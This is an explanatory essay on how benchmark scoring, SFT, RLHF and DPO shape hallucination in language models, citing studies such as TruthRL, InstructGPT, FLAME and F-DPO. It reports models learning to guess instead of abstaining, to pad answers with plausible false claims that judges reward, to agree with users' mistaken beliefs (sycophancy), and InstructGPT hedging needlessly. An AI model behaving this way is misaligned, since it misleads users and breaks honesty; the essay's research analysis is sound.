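Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the second will score higher because some of its guesses will be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and several other prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

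OpenAI illustrates the problem by comparing two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table show the published percentages, and the rest show the results of applying the three penalties to them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
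| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 per wrong answer would put the more cautious model ahead. With a penalty of 1, even the more cautious model would score slightly below one that never answers, because fewer than half of its answers were right.

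Evaluations can contribute to hallucinations if developers choose between models by accuracy, or use the same scoring rule as a training reward. They don't cause hallucinations directly, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since adding a few specialised hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

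"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination starts before any fine-tuning. Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from other facts. For these, the theory predicts that a base model's hallucination rate will be at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can still reduce false answers by teaching the model to abstain.

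### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the scoring rule by training the same models with two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose four answers include one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. Under the second rule, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.25. The abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely. If two answers are correct and one is wrong, the average is 0.25 and training makes the abstention less likely. Training therefore favors abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which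 matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. Under the first rule, an abstention never scores better than a wrong answer.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, which it answered from memory. The model had already been through instruction tuning. The share of questions it left unanswered is 100% minus the shares it answered correctly and wrongly.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
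|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, including "I don't know" | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that also distinguishes abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

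Rewarding only correct answers produced the most correct answers, but the model stopped abstaining altogether and gave about 10 percentage points more wrong answers than before training. With the other reward, accuracy fell by about one point, while wrong answers fell by more than 32 points. When the model did answer, it was right about 60% of the time, up from 38%.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern. The reward that distinguished abstention lowered its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% and its correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

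The drawback was clearer on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four question sets. Llama answered 16.4% of questions correctly after training with the reward for correct answers only, but 8.2% with the reward that distinguished abstention. With the latter reward, it declined about three-quarters of the questions, including some that it could have answered, but its wrong answers fell from 83.6% to 16.0%.

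Wei and colleagues also found signs that the original Llama model could usefully gauge its own uncertainty. When they sampled many answers to a question and took the most common one, the model made fewer mistakes and abstained more often. SFT on correct answers and training with the reward for correct answers both weakened this ability.

The experiment compared reward-based training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that used "I don't know" labels to teach abstention. On Llama, SFT led to more wrong answers and fewer correct ones than training with the best reward. On Qwen, wrong answers were about equally common, at 11.3% and 12.9%, but the SFT model gave about half as many correct answers as the reward-trained model.

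This favours reward-based training, but the two methods used very different thresholds for treating a question as unknown. The SFT data used "I don't know" as the target answer only if all 256 sampled answers to a training question were wrong. SFT thus trained the model to answer even if it had been right only once in 256 attempts, whereas the reward encouraged it to abstain when it was more likely to be wrong than right. A fairer comparison would use SFT labels based on a 50% threshold.

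Rewards helped further when the models could use retrieved documents. With the reward that treated abstention separately, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Truthfulness and accuracy can improve together when the prompt contains useful evidence.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reward-based training for reasoning can also make models less likely to abstain. The threshold predicts this when a reward checks only whether the final answer is right.

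### InstructGPT's mixed results

In RLHF, the penalty for a wrong answer is set indirectly. It depends on whether people notice false claims, how strongly they mark them down, and how well the reward model learns those judgements.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. The first used customers' requests that should be answered using only the supplied text, such as requests to summarize an article. InstructGPT added information that was not in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

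That comparison leaves out the model trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI included that model in the table released with InstructGPT. The table combines results from models of different sizes. TruthfulQA, the second measure, has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Answers with invented content | TruthfulQA score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
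| SFT | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

InstructGPT's rate of invented content is lower here than the 21% in the paper, but both figures are more than twice the SFT rate. SFT alone therefore reduced invented content more than the full process did, but only the reward-trained model did better on TruthfulQA.

This is a real objection to the claim that RLHF fixes hallucination, but it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the additional hallucinations, since the two models' training also differed in other ways. The measure also treats anything absent from the supplied text as invented, even a true fact that the model adds to a summary. Because the prompts supplied the facts, the test provides little evidence for or against Goldberg's imitation argument.

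TruthfulQA results depended on the prompt and on whether an answer had to be informative as well as true to count as a success. "I have no comment" is always true but gives the user no information. The table shows automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The first prompt contained six example questions with answers, and the second added an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

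| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Examples only: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| With the instruction: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| With the instruction: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

When the prompt contained only examples, SFT greatly increased the share of true answers, but almost all of the additional true answers were uninformative. InstructGPT gave many more answers that were both true and informative. When the prompt asked for caution, the SFT model gave more true answers than InstructGPT, but fewer that were also informative.

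A version trained with rewards but without the added pretraining text did better than both on the cautious prompt. Its answers were true 94.4% of the time, and true and informative 58.8% of the time. So the effect of RLHF depended on the details of training as well as on the use of human preferences.

These automatic scores overstate the reward-trained models' gains, as two researchers thanked in the paper's acknowledgements pointed out. Based on human ratings, Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over GPT-3 as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

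Human feedback also taught InstructGPT to hedge when there was little reason to. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict the result accurately. Rewarding a model for sounding cautious doesn't necessarily teach it when caution is appropriate, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain knowledge.

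### How a preference for detail adds false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that both SFT and preference training can make answers less factual. They tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, then used DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning. The tuned model rated several of its own answers to each instruction, and DPO trained it to favour the higher-rated ones.

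An automatic checker split the models' answers into claims and looked for support for each. The table shows the results for biographies of 183 people and for the factual requests in AlpacaEval. The counts of correct and wrong claims are averages per biography.

| Training | Biographies: share of claims correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Factual requests: share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
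| Base model with examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6% |
| SFT, then DPO for following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6% |
| SFT, then DPO for factual accuracy | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 48.2% |
| SFT, then DPO for both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45.0% |

SFT accounted for most of the drop in biography accuracy. DPO for instruction following lowered accuracy slightly further, even though an automatic judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 73% of comparisons on general requests.

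A model can become more popular and less accurate at the same time by giving longer answers. If a judge likes detail and doesn't check it, adding a plausible claim raises the score whether or not the claim is true. DPO made biographies about 22% longer. The average biography gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 30% of the net addition was correct. When asked for actors who had started their careers on Broadway, the SFT model listed names, while the DPO model also gave details about each person.

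More detail does not always lower the share of correct claims. On AlpacaEval's factual requests, DPO made answers 64% longer and raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%, because a little over half of the net added claims were correct. The number of wrong claims per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6. Biographies may be more prone to a drop in accuracy because a model soon runs out of facts about an obscure person. The DPO model's detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, whose name is rarely mentioned, had many errors, while its biography of the better-known Ji Sung was mostly correct.

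A smaller experiment shows that the source of the preferred answers matters too. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write biographies, and compared two kinds of preference pair:

- **The model's own answers.** The checker chose the more accurate biography in each pair. After DPO, 41.6% of the model's claims were correct, up from 39.1% for the base model with examples.
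- **Answers written with retrieved documents.** These were more accurate than the model's own, and DPO trained the model to prefer them. Without the documents, only 23.5% of its claims were correct.

Training on more accurate answers made the model much less accurate, probably because those answers contained facts the model had not learned. Training a model on comparisons between good and bad answers has the same problem as imitation if the good answer depends on knowledge the model lacks.

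For factual instructions, the full FLAME method replaces the human answers in SFT with answers from the base model. It then adds preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy to the ordinary DPO data. The resulting model got 47.9% of the claims in its biographies right, compared with 42.3% after the standard process, and followed instructions about equally well. It also made slightly more correct claims per biography, so it didn't become more accurate just by saying less.

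However, no tuned version matched the base model's 53.1% on biographies. Using the base model's own answers for SFT may also help only some models, since Becker and colleagues found no such benefit with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Correcting the preference data

A simpler approach is to reverse preference pairs in which people or automatic judges favoured a false answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called F-DPO. If a judge prefers a confident answer that Sydney is Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the preferred answer before training.

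It also makes the model work harder to separate true answers from false ones. For each pair, the loss is:

**loss = −log σ(β(m − λd))**

Here m is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and β sets how much that change counts. The value of d is 1 if only the rejected answer contains a hallucination and 0 if the two answers have the same label. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the extra requirement.

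If m and β are both 1, ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.31. If d is also 1 and λ is 2, the loss rises to 1.31, so training continues to push the two answers apart. When both answers are factual or both contain hallucinations, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The team began with a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and the team created more false answers by inserting plausible errors into correct ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. After training, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, and the team counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination.

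| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven and better than the starting model in six. The exception was the smallest Gemma model, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the starting models is slightly too strong.

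The comparison shows that the choice of preferred answers can determine whether preference training increases or reduces hallucination. But all seven models had already been instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show whether F-DPO would work better than SFT from the same base model.

The size of the reduction is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. A model could improve its score by learning to avoid claims that GPT-4o-mini labels false, even when those labels are wrong. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions don't rely on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. On the version with one correct option per question, F-DPO raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%. This suggests the improvement is real, though more modest than the fall in its hallucination rate from 7.2% to 0.8% implies.

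### Agreement with users' mistakes

A model may also give a false answer because the user seems to believe it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Rewarding "I don't know" doesn't directly address this, because the model may answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion.

Supervised instruction tuning can make sycophancy worse. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion. Models also agreed with plainly incorrect sums when the user did, although they could recognise the errors. Further supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer reduced the problem, so the training examples mattered as well as the objective.

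Preference training carries a similar risk because people may prefer answers that agree with them. If raters share a mistaken belief, the reward model can learn to score answers that repeat it highly. In the Olmo 3 study described earlier, sycophancy rose after DPO and persisted through training with verifiable rewards. Those rewards check whether an answer is correct, but they may give a model little practice with users who insist on a wrong one.

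InstructGPT also sometimes answered questions as if their mistaken assumptions were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories, followed by a note that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. GPT-3 also answered as if the premise were true, so in this case human feedback didn't cause the problem but failed to remove it.

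### Guessing rates in current models

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

**guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)**

The firm published the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

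| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

A model with a low rate usually declines when it would otherwise be wrong, but it may still make more mistakes overall than a model with a higher rate, because the calculation leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20, making 10 mistakes. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the other 60, making 12 mistakes despite its lower rate. The rate also doesn't show how many questions a model declined but could have answered.

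The spread shows that a capable model can avoid guessing on most of the questions it can't answer. But it can't show whether SFT or rewards caused the difference, because the four models also differ in their base models, training data and reasoning effort. Two developers could both use reward-based training and get very different rates if one penalised wrong answers and the other just rewarded correct ones.
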